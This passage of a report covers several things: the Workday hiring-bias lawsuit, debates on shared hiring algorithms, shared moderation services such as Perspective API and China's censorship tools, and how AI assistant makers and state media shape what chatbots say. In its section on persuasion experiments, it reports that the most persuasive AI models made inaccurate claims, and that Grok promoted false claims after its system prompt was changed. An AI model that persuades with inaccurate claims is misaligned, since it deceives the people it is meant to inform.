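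Mobley's main claim is disparate impact, that the software disadvantages people by race, age or disability whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed a claim of intentional discrimination but in July 2024 let the rest continue, including the argument that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that four more applicants have since joined the case.

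On 22 June 2026 Lin largely refused another request from Workday to dismiss the suit, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She let claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law go ahead, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that California law should not cover applicants and jobs in other states. The plaintiffs replied that the scoring and rejections came from systems that Workday built and ran at its California headquarters, and Lin accepted this as enough for now, according to the law firm Duane Morris's podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates.

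Workday calls the claims false. It told ITPro that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that its customers control the process, and that the software considers only job qualifications.

Mobley's hundred rejections are consistent with systemic rejection, but one person's record cannot establish it. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, about 1 applicant in 170 would fail 100 times in a row. If the chance was 2%, about 1 in 8 would. The case has not yet settled how far the employers relied on the same scoring, which would matter more than the number of rejections.

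### The dispute over a single rule

Mobley's case concerns groups that the law protects. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman make a broader complaint. They argue that an arbitrary rule is not usually a serious wrong in itself. If a manager rejects everyone who uses a certain typeface, good applicants lose out, but they can apply to other firms. When every firm uses the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, the same arbitrary rule excludes them everywhere. They lose a wide range of opportunities without a reason that would justify so large a loss. This would be wrong even if the people affected had nothing else in common.

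Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mention Kyle Behm, who kept failing to get jobs and eventually learned that all the firms were using the same algorithm, which seemed to mark him down for a mental health condition. But they doubt that sharing an algorithm excludes more people. If 90 firms each have one job, and they rank 100 candidates the same way, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on until ten people are left without work. If the firms use 90 different rankings, ten people are still left without work, though probably not the same ten.

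They also argue that a shared ranking is not clearly more likely than separate rankings to shut out a whole racial or other social group. A single ranking does this only if it puts every member of the group in the bottom ten. Ninety separate rankings can shut out the group even if none of them is that harsh, because someone whom every firm ranks second can lose to a different favourite each time. Sharing is more dangerous if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but separate algorithms may be riskier if none is.

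An applicant who fails the pymetrics games leaves room for somebody else. This is a good answer to the fear that shared algorithms raise unemployment, and it limits what the pymetrics study can show. Simulations by Kim and colleagues also make shared models look less harmful. When every firm had one job to fill and used the same model, the people who got jobs ended up in ones they liked better, because the highest-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose. Sending many applications also gave less of an advantage. A person who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to get a job as one who applied to a single firm, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

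The argument about numbers is a weaker reply to Creel and Hellman's complaint, which is about why a particular person loses out. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new experience and credentials, so the same people would not lose out every year. The pymetrics system did not do this in the short run. It reused a person's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly could not give its other clients new results during that time. Creel suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening, which would give such a person another chance.

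Hedden and Raghavan think the better objection to sharing is that it wastes information. For example, if two firms use the same list, they lose the chance for one to notice a star applicant the other missed. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that made separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. A shared estimate that averaged all the separate ones led to even better hires, but someone would first have to collect them, which may be too expensive to be practical.

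A shared system may also stop learning. Suppose the first results for a good but unusual kind of candidate have a one-in-five chance of looking bad, after which a system never selects that kind again. A single shared system would miss these candidates 20% of the time, while five systems learning independently would all miss them only 0.03% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan proved a similar result for choices that many people can make at once, such as which product to buy. In hiring, firms have to try less favoured candidates because other firms have already taken the best ones, but separate systems still did better in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations. Large platforms such as Google reduce the problem by deliberately showing some results that they rate lower.

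### Bank accounts and posts

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers applies only where supply is limited. They extend it to college places and to loans, on the grounds that lenders have a certain amount of money to lend. This is convincing for college places but less so for loans, because a bank that finds fewer acceptable borrowers can put its money elsewhere. They admit that the argument fails for film awards, since every jury could give its prize to the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

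A bank that refuses one customer does not have to accept another in their place, as an employer with a job to fill does. Suppose 100,000 people each apply to four banks, and each bank refuses 5% of them. If the banks decide independently, probably no more than one or two people will be refused by all four. If the banks use the same model and cut-off, they will all refuse the same 5,000. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would exclude more people if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score. They set this case aside because separate algorithms would then have to create more jobs. Separate decisions by banks would lead to more accounts, so that reason does not apply to them.

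For online speech, the fixed-supply argument works better for ranking posts than for removing them. The top of a feed has limited room, as a shortlist does, so pushing one post down moves another up. A social network that removes a post does not have to publish another in its place, so if every network uses the same classifier with the same cut-off, more posts will be removed from all of them.

Competition could still lead services to make different decisions. Hedden and Raghavan point out that nobody would watch a second awards show that always copied the first. Similarly, a bank could profit by accepting good customers whom its rivals wrongly refuse, and a social network could attract people whose posts others remove. To do that, the bank or network would have to notice that the shared model was wrong and be free to overrule it.

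## How can shared moderation tools set the limits of speech on many platforms?

A platform that buys its moderation from another company can usually overrule that supplier, because the supplier returns a score and the platform decides how to act on it. But the supplier decides what the score measures, and one update can change what speech is allowed on every platform that leaves its settings alone. In China, the law also takes away most of a platform's freedom to disagree.

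### One post, from score to appeal

Suppose the caterer writes "Only an idiot would vote for this tax" on the social network. The network sends the sentence to a supplier, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, say 0.84 for insult, 0.78 for toxicity and 0.02 for threat. Under its own rules, the network might publish a post if every score is below 0.6, send it to a moderator if the highest score is between 0.6 and 0.9, and hide it if any score is higher. Her highest score is 0.84, so a moderator reviews the post and hides it.

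Other platforms use the same scores differently. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes platforms where staff make every decision with the score as a guide, others where staff see only the posts near the cut-off, and others where the software acts alone. Letting the software act alone is cheapest, and a small blog may have nobody to check its decisions. Instead of deleting a post, a platform can also add a warning, restrict the post by age or country, or stop recommending it.

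The caterer appeals to the network because she has no dealings with the supplier. The network's staff can restore her post but can't correct the model, so a similar post will probably get a similar score.

The supplier chooses the categories, the people who label the training examples, the instructions those people follow, and when to retrain. Its model ranks posts from mildest to worst, and the platform decides where to set the cut-off, what to do with posts above it, and how to use any human review. Moving the cut-off makes moderation stricter or more lenient, but it can't correct the ranking. If the model gives "I am a gay man" a higher score than a real insult, no cut-off will allow the first and block the second.

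That sentence comes from a real case. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, recall that an early version of Google's moderation tool scored it as toxic merely because it named an identity. (Platforms also check uploads against shared lists of banned files, but a classifier has to judge posts that nobody has seen before.)

### Perspective API

The tool was Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It was free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment-software company OpenWeb used it. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a plugin that let each forum's administrators choose the scores at which it would warn users before they posted or flag posts for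 review.

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But its labelling instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition, so platforms got a broader measure than the definition suggested. The toxicity score was also easy to misread. Jigsaw had scaled it against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.8 did not mean that 80% of readers would object. The system read only the first 501 characters of a comment, so an insult after that point could not affect the score.

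Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers or a record of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect. They took about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020, and scored the same fragments again in February 2023. With a cut-off of 0.5, the number of toxic fragments fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 had stopped being toxic and 232 had become toxic. (The paper gives the fall as 49%, although these counts make it 46%.)

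The sentences in the dataset were deliberately chosen from across the whole range of scores, so scores in an ordinary comment section, where most posts are mild, might have changed by a different amount. Still, a forum that kept the same cut-off throughout would have been enforcing a different rule by 2023, possibly without anyone there knowing.

The updates may have been improvements, since slurs change and a model that never learns new ones gets worse. Suppliers also retrain to reduce bias, as with "I am a gay man". Neither paper reports that Jigsaw used an update to favour a political view. But a company could do so, and the platforms would see only that some scores had gone up and others down.

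Researchers also depended on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter text before training language models, and Google and its AI lab DeepMind both report having done this. Perspective wrongly flagged African-American English and slurs that gay people had reclaimed, so filtering removed a disproportionate amount of such text from the training data. Researchers then used Perspective to grade some of the resulting models, so the test couldn't reveal what the filter had removed. Updates to Perspective also changed the grades. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a well-known comparison of 37 language models, one of OpenAI's models moved from 35th place to 23rd.

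### What the closure shows

Perspective will stop working on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

The closure is good evidence that many separately owned publishers and forums depend on one company, because its decision switches off a component they built into their software. They will have to choose a replacement and set new cut-offs, since a score of 0.8 from one supplier doesn't mean the same as 0.8 from another. Discourse's staff have already advised forums to migrate.

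Closing Perspective does not cause any posts to be removed. A forum that does nothing in response will have one filter fewer and may remove less than before. Even while it was running, Perspective was only partly a unified control layer. Jigsaw could change the scores for everyone, but each platform could ignore them, and some alternatives were free.

Alternatives to Perspective may create the same dependence. OpenAI's moderation service is also free. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. They want a successor to Perspective that records its versions and has several funders, so that it can continue if one withdraws. They also point out that Jigsaw published far more about Perspective's errors than its competitors did about theirs, so Perspective's faults are better known and not necessarily worse.

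### Errors by service and by group

*Lost in Moderation*, a 2025 audit, is the most thorough comparison of commercial moderation services. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024, using four collections of text in which half the examples were hateful. The services' error rates differed greatly on one of these collections, Civil Comments, which contains fairly long comments written by people.

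| Service | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Switching supplier could change what a platform removes more than rewriting its rules would. When hateful comments are rare, software that removes comments without human review can remove more harmless comments than hateful ones, even with a low error rate. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 comments are hateful. At the rates above, Amazon's service would catch about 28 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 73 of the other 970.

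The next table shows how well each service in the audit separated hateful from harmless statements about four groups. The statements come from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection that focuses on hate without slurs. Each figure is roughly how often the service scored a hateful statement higher than a harmless one, so 50% is no better than chance.

| Service | Women | LGBTQIA+ people | Disabled people | Jewish people |
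|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| Amazon | 86% | 69% | 80% | 77% |
| OpenAI | 82% | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 71% | 49% | 68% | 64% |
| Google | 76% | 57% | 41% | 49% |

Google's service labelled 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people as toxic, although only 200 were, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. But which groups the services handle best depends on the text. On HateXplain, a collection of short, explicit posts, Amazon, Google and OpenAI all did best on posts about LGBTQIA+ people.

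All five tools tended to miss hate that used no slurs and to flag people who were arguing against hate or reclaiming a slur. At the cut-off the audit used, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, although it ranked hateful statements above harmless ones 83% of the time. A lower cut-off would have caught more of them, and platforms can choose their own cut-off. They don't control the weaknesses that all the tools share, so someone who quotes a slur to condemn it could be flagged on several platforms even if each uses a different tool.

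Guggenberger (2023) argues in *Moderating Monopolies* that concentration magnifies moderation mistakes, because one misjudgement by a company like Meta affects so many people. His argument is about platforms, and it applies to suppliers of moderation tools only as far as platforms act on the tools' scores automatically. Nobody has counted how many platforms do this, and according to the audit, there is no systematic research even on how widely platforms use each service.

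### China's market in censorship tools

China is the clearest existing case of shared moderation tools that serve one authority. Chinese law makes platform companies responsible for policing what their users post, which the government calls "self-discipline". Small companies that can't build a censorship system can buy one. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, names Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance as the leading sellers.

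Tencent uses its Tianyu system on its own services, including the messaging app WeChat, and sells it to smaller internet and media companies. Tianyu checks text, images, audio and video for anything that might break government rules. Another Tencent product can screen nicknames and group chats in workplace software. Baidu's system compares a post's score with thresholds to decide whether to block the post, limit its spread or send it to a human reviewer. Customers can rent the system over the internet or install it on their own servers, and use different settings for live streams and forums. A companion product for human reviewers records each decision and the rule behind it, and uses the decisions to train the model.

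This is the same pipeline that handled the caterer's post, and the platform still sets the cut-offs and employs the reviewers. But the party-state decides what counts as harmful, and a platform that is too lenient is liable. A small company that leaves Tencent for Baidu, or runs the software on its own machines, still has to enforce the same rules because the control comes from the law. The shared tools make compliance affordable for small platforms, which would otherwise need to hire more censors or build their own software.

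Ryan and colleagues report that users generally don't know how companies reach moderation decisions and have no formal way to appeal them. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about immortality in September 2025, after microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing whether people might live to 150. The message appeared on his computer but disappeared from his phone, and his colleague never received it. Another user tried the same phrase with the same result. These are two people's accounts, but they suggest how hard it can be for a sender to notice that a message has been blocked.

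The system still needs many human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues studied about 100 job advertisements for content reviewers in 2025 and found employers asking for "political acumen" and, in some cases, Uyghur or Tibetan. Most of the jobs paid 3,000–6,000 yuan a month (about $420–840). Software has trouble with satire, coded language and changes in the party line. The reviewers' corrections help to train it, and Ryan and colleagues expect it to need fewer reviewers in future.

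Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes a deeper limit on AI censorship, which scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". The more a government suppresses dissent, the fewer examples of it there are to train its models on, and people invent puns and euphemisms that the models weren't trained to recognize. Posts from foreign platforms only partly fill the gap, because people who can speak freely don't use the same coded language. Law also thinks it is unclear whether AI has made censorship much cheaper.

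The evidence on the products is thinner. Much of it comes from the sellers' own descriptions, which are more reliable on what the products offer than on how well they work. The case study of ByteDance covers the company's own video app, Douyin, and the chapter on censorship gives no figures for how many smaller companies buy these systems. Beijing also regulates what chatbots may say, but platforms would be liable for their users' posts even if chatbots did not exist.

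### Models that follow each community's rules

A newer kind of classifier takes the platform's written policy as an input, along with the post. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small open-weight model to do this by showing it the same posts with opposite labels under different policies. For example, a post that contains a slur but no threat would break a policy that bans all slurs but not one that bans only threats. To label the post correctly under both, the model has to use the policy, because a model that has only learned what hate speech usually looks like will get one of them wrong.

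This works only if the policies are clear. Chakrabarti and colleagues drafted each policy, had a language model reword it, and used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the same posts under both versions. Where the labels differed, people looked at the post and tightened the policy's wording. They repeated this until the two versions nearly always produced the same label.

On posts and policies that it had not seen in training, CoPE scored 91% for hate speech, against 87% for the much larger GPT-4o. These are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged posts that were correctly flagged) with recall (the share of posts that should have been flagged and were). On an outside dataset, both models scored 84%. CoPE's weakest category was harassment, at 73%. The model is small enough to run on a single graphics card and returns a result in less than a fifth of a second.

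Ten forums could download CoPE and give it incompatible policies, so they would depend on the same component without moderating alike. A forum that disagreed with a decision could edit its policy the same day, which Perspective's customers could not do.

But Chakrabarti and Willner's company, Zentropi, makes CoPE and supplied most of the test data. The tests covered only English text and yes-or-no answers. CoPE is also built on a Google model and learned from labels produced by a GPT-4 tool, so it may have picked up some of the larger companies' tendencies. Hartmann and colleagues add that with models of this kind, whoever writes the instructions chooses the definition, and people track changes to instructions no better than changes to models.

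### Bluesky's labels in practice

The social network Bluesky also lets users choose their moderators. According to *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), anyone can run a labeller, a service that attaches labels such as "rude" or "spam" to posts, and anyone can subscribe to one. For many labels, users can decide whether to hide the post, see a warning first or ignore the label, so two people can read the same network under different rules.

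Bluesky's own labeller applies by default to every account on a network of nearly 40 million users, but people have to find and subscribe to any others. Bluesky can also issue takedown labels, which apply to everyone.

Because Bluesky publishes its labels, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) could audit the official labeller's work in 2025 for *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*. They judged 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 83.7% were harmful. They then checked 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true share labelled could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%. The labeller missed all 17 harmful posts that needed a label staff apply by hand, such as "rude". Staff mostly see what users report, and the median "rude" label arrived after 8.4 days.

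Bluesky buys image scores from a company called Hive and applies its own rules to them. For example, it labels an image as self-harm if Hive's score for that category is at least 0.96. Singh and colleagues ran Bluesky's published rules on unlabelled images that resembled labelled ones, and found 36 harmful images that both the rules and Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases, Hive's score was fairly high but below Bluesky's cut-off. In the other 14, Hive gave a high score in a category for which Bluesky had no rule. Bluesky's choices explain these misses more than Hive's model does. The published rules date from 2024 and may have changed since, though they reproduced 93% of the labels in the test.

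Software also mislabelled some political speech. When users posted an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery, Bluesky labelled the posts as self-harm. Appeals can correct such mistakes, but slowly. Bluesky says it mostly applies its label for sexual themes in art after an artist appeals against an automated label. The median delay for the art label was 10.8 days, while the automated label usually takes seconds.

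Models that read a written policy might do better. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), such models reached an F1 score of 0.60 on random Bluesky posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Models that learned from examples of past decisions did about as well. The paper shares several authors with the audit.

Bluesky also runs labellers for Germany, Turkey, Brazil, India and Russia to comply with national law. Each applies to anyone who connects from that country, and users can't switch it off. These labellers have issued few labels so far. Singh and colleagues found 68 from the German one, 31 from the Turkish one, 16 from the Brazilian one and none from the Indian or Russian ones, while Bluesky itself issued more than 18 million labels in 2025. But if a government wanted more posts hidden, Bluesky could use these labellers to do it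 without building anything new.

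## What can the maker of an AI assistant change about what people learn?

The maker of an AI assistant can change what information the assistant's model contains, which views its answers favour and which topics it will not discuss. Users see only the answers, so they tend to notice crude changes but may miss subtle ones. In experiments, one conversation with a model that argued for a position moved people's opinions by about 10 percentage points, but most of the effect faded within months. The experiments did not test the effect of slightly slanted everyday answers over years.

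### From a list of links to one answer

When the caterer types her question about permits into an ordinary search engine, she gets a ranked list of pages. The ranking favours some pages, but she can open the town council's page and a trade association's page and notice that they disagree. An assistant with web access runs the searches itself, passes the text of some pages to a foundation model, and shows her the model's reply. Without web access, the model writes from what it learned in training. Either way, the sources are selected and the answer is worded before she reads anything.

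*From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) points out that a company can take down a post or page, but a generated answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it. The maker has to shape it in advance through training, instructions and filters. A company that runs an assistant therefore makes editorial choices whether or not it has political aims.

Many people now get answers from AI assistants. *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* (Silva, 2026) reports Google's figure of more than one billion monthly users for AI Mode, its conversational search engine. Google has about 90% of the world search market and often puts people into AI Mode by default. A monthly user may have tried it only once, so the figure doesn't measure how much people rely on it. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a six-country survey in which the share of people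 using generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

An opinion article on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, collects industry figures on how this affects publishers. Chatbots account for less than 1% of publishers' referral page views, even after ChatGPT's referrals more than tripled in a year. Many people may still rely on chatbots, since someone who is satisfied with an answer has no reason to click. By late 2025, nearly 70% of Google searches ended without a click to an outside site. Over two years, search referrals fell by about 60% for the smallest publishers and 22% for the largest, though AI answers may be only part of the reason.

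The article also cites a 2025 study that compared 27 language models with a basic web search across 155 topics and 12 countries. Nearly all the models gave a narrower range of claims than the search.

### Three levers inside a model

Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for making AI safe can also be used for censorship. They compare three methods: filtering the training data, training the model's preferences, and adding instructions or filters at run time. The table gives their ratings of access, cost and depth. The judgements about visibility draw on the cases below.

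| Lever | Who has access | Cost | Depth of the change | Visibility to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Whoever runs the full training process | Very high | Fundamental | Low, since a missing fact looks like ordinary ignorance |
| Training preferences | Whoever holds the weights | Moderate to high | Persistent, though users can sometimes get round it | Refusals are easy to see, but a slant shows only over many questions |
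| Run-time instructions and filters | Whoever runs the service | Negligible to moderate | Superficial | The instructions are usually secret, but a sudden change in answers stands out |

**Filtering training data.** Makers collect huge numbers of web pages and discard many of them using lists of blocked sites, counts of obscene words, and classifiers that score each page's quality. The same tools could remove every page about a strike or a massacre. The model could then describe the event only if later training or a document given to it supplied the facts. Changing the filter requires training a new model, so only rich companies can use this method.

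Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times investigation that found Chinese companies filtering out politically "problematic" information and building databases of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has worked on a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. But makers can also filter data to reduce a government's influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model, explains that Russian law suppresses alternative views on some topics, so Russian-language pages about them disproportionately repeat the state's position. The model's developers therefore filter Russian text more heavily than other text. In both cases, users have to trust the maker's judgement about what to leave out.

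**Training preferences.** After the first stage of training, a maker teaches the model which answers to prefer. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training rewards answers that the second model scores highly. A maker could slant the result by choosing raters who share its politics. Some makers instead train the model to follow written principles, which are easier to change because the maker can edit a sentence rather than collect thousands of new ratings. These changes alter the weights, so they reach every service that rents the new version. They affect the model less deeply than changes to the training data, and people with the weights can remove them through further training.

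China's rules require companies to make their chatbots' answers serve the state. Since August 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China has required generated content to reflect core socialist values and has banned content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. The regulator reportedly tells companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and repeat the Party's positions on Taiwan. As with China's moderation tools, changing supplier makes little difference, because both makers answer to the same regulator.

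**Run-time instructions and filters.** Before each conversation, most assistants receive hidden instructions, called a system prompt, about what role to play and what to avoid. An employee can rewrite this prompt in minutes. Separate filters can also block a question or an answer. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then saw a refusal replace it, so the model itself could evidently still produce the criticism.

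The best-known Western example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025, Musk promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, including ones about left-wing violence and non-binary genders, and Grok's tone soon changed. It also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann, relying on press reports, attribute these shifts to changes in the system prompt. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic. This confirms the cause, but not who ordered the change or why.

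Grok praised Hitler and disputed the number of people killed in the Holocaust after xAI instructed it to be more "politically incorrect", effects the company presumably didn't want. Google suspended Gemini's feature for generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones. Outsiders noticed both failures because the results were bizarre. People would have no reason to post screenshots of a small, consistent slant in answers about local taxes, so these cases are little evidence of how often makers quietly change what their assistants tell people.

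### The app and the developer interface

When a maker changes the system prompt in its own app, the change does not automatically reach other companies that rent the model through its API, because they normally write their own instructions. Any filters the maker applies to those companies may also differ from those in its app.

In *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 give the same answers through their apps as through their APIs. During one week in October 2025, they put 100 statements about religion, politics, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to each model by both routes. They concluded that the apps consistently restrict content more than the APIs do.

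The two researchers who read the answers found only a small difference between the apps and the APIs. They rated Gemini's app as more restrictive in 6 cases and its API in 4. For ChatGPT, the numbers were 3 and 1. They saw no difference in the remaining cases. Ratings by two AI judges showed larger gaps, but one judge agreed with the researchers on only 14% of the ChatGPT comparisons. A separate classifier labelled 86% of ChatGPT's app answers as restricted, against 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it labelled fewer app answers (78%) than API answers (89%) as restricted.

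Answer length differed more clearly. Gemini's API answers were about a third longer than its app answers, while ChatGPT's app answers were about twice as long as its API answers. An auditor who tests only the API, which is much easier to automate, may miss what most users see. The results also suggest that a company can control its own app without controlling every service that rents its model.

### Text that reaches rival models

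A government or a wealthy owner can also influence models that it doesn't run, by publishing large amounts of text that many makers collect as training data. The best evidence comes from six studies by Waight and colleagues, most of them about China. The researchers gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

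They then searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state material, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was between 3% and 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a maker couldn't remove most of this material by blocking official websites.

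Makers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state material and gave the models the first ten words of each. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

The researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model, extra training on scripted articles to see whether such text changes its answers. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and general web text had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine raters, who didn't know which answer was which, judged the answer to the Chinese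 question more favourable to the government in 75.3% of pairs. For questions that weren't about China, the split was about even.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. This is a correlation, and people in those countries may write about politics differently for other reasons. The researchers also could not train a commercial model without the state text to see what would change. The paper's audits used older models, but Waight and colleagues say they replicated three of the six studies on the newest ones.

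Readers of a state newspaper can see who published it. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

State media's share of the text available to train AI models varies greatly by language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media supplied only 0.19% of pages in a large English training collection in 2025, but 17.8% in Uyghur, which has far less text online. Within the English share, pages from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mainly because independent public broadcasters and similar outlets blocked the software that collects web pages. Publishers that block AI companies to protect their work may therefore leave state propaganda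 with a larger share of what those companies can collect.

The rise depends partly on which outlets are classified as state-controlled. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 classification to every year, and unlike earlier versions, it includes the US government's international broadcasters. With the 2022 classification, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State-produced text can also affect an answer when an assistant searches the web. Li and colleagues tested four older models on 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. When they gave a model articles from one country's state media, its answers moved towards that country's claims, especially if the articles were in English. Agreement with Wikipedia fell in 8 of 16 comparisons and rose in 2. Giving the models articles from all the countries in a dispute made their answers more consistent between languages, but moved them furthest from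 Wikipedia's position.

Rival assistants often cite the same websites. CircleID reports that 15 websites received 68% of the more than 680 million citations in a 2026 index of citations from five AI products. Anyone who gained control of one of those websites could affect what several companies' assistants tell people.

A government that puts text on the web for AI models to train on has much less control than a maker has over its own system prompt. The government can't choose the wording of a particular answer, its text may have no effect until the next training run, and makers can filter it out or outweigh it with other sources. But a user who switches to another company's assistant may not escape the influence, because both companies collect text from the same web.

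### Do slanted answers change minds?

The largest experiments on persuasion come from overlapping teams that include researchers at Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group.

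Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points across the conditions tested. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written.

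Most of the differences in persuasiveness came from choices that makers or their customers control. Two versions of GPT-4o released several months apart differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later training. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training would add only 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the user added about 0.4. So a service that rents a model could become more persuasive when the maker updates the model.

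More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. But with the newer GPT-4o, that instruction cut the share of accurate claims to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

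In later experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people weren't good at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

These later experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The models' main advantage seems to have been how much text they could produce. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI.

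The effects faded a lot. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the team recontacted 2,782 participants from the later experiments, a median of 10 months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

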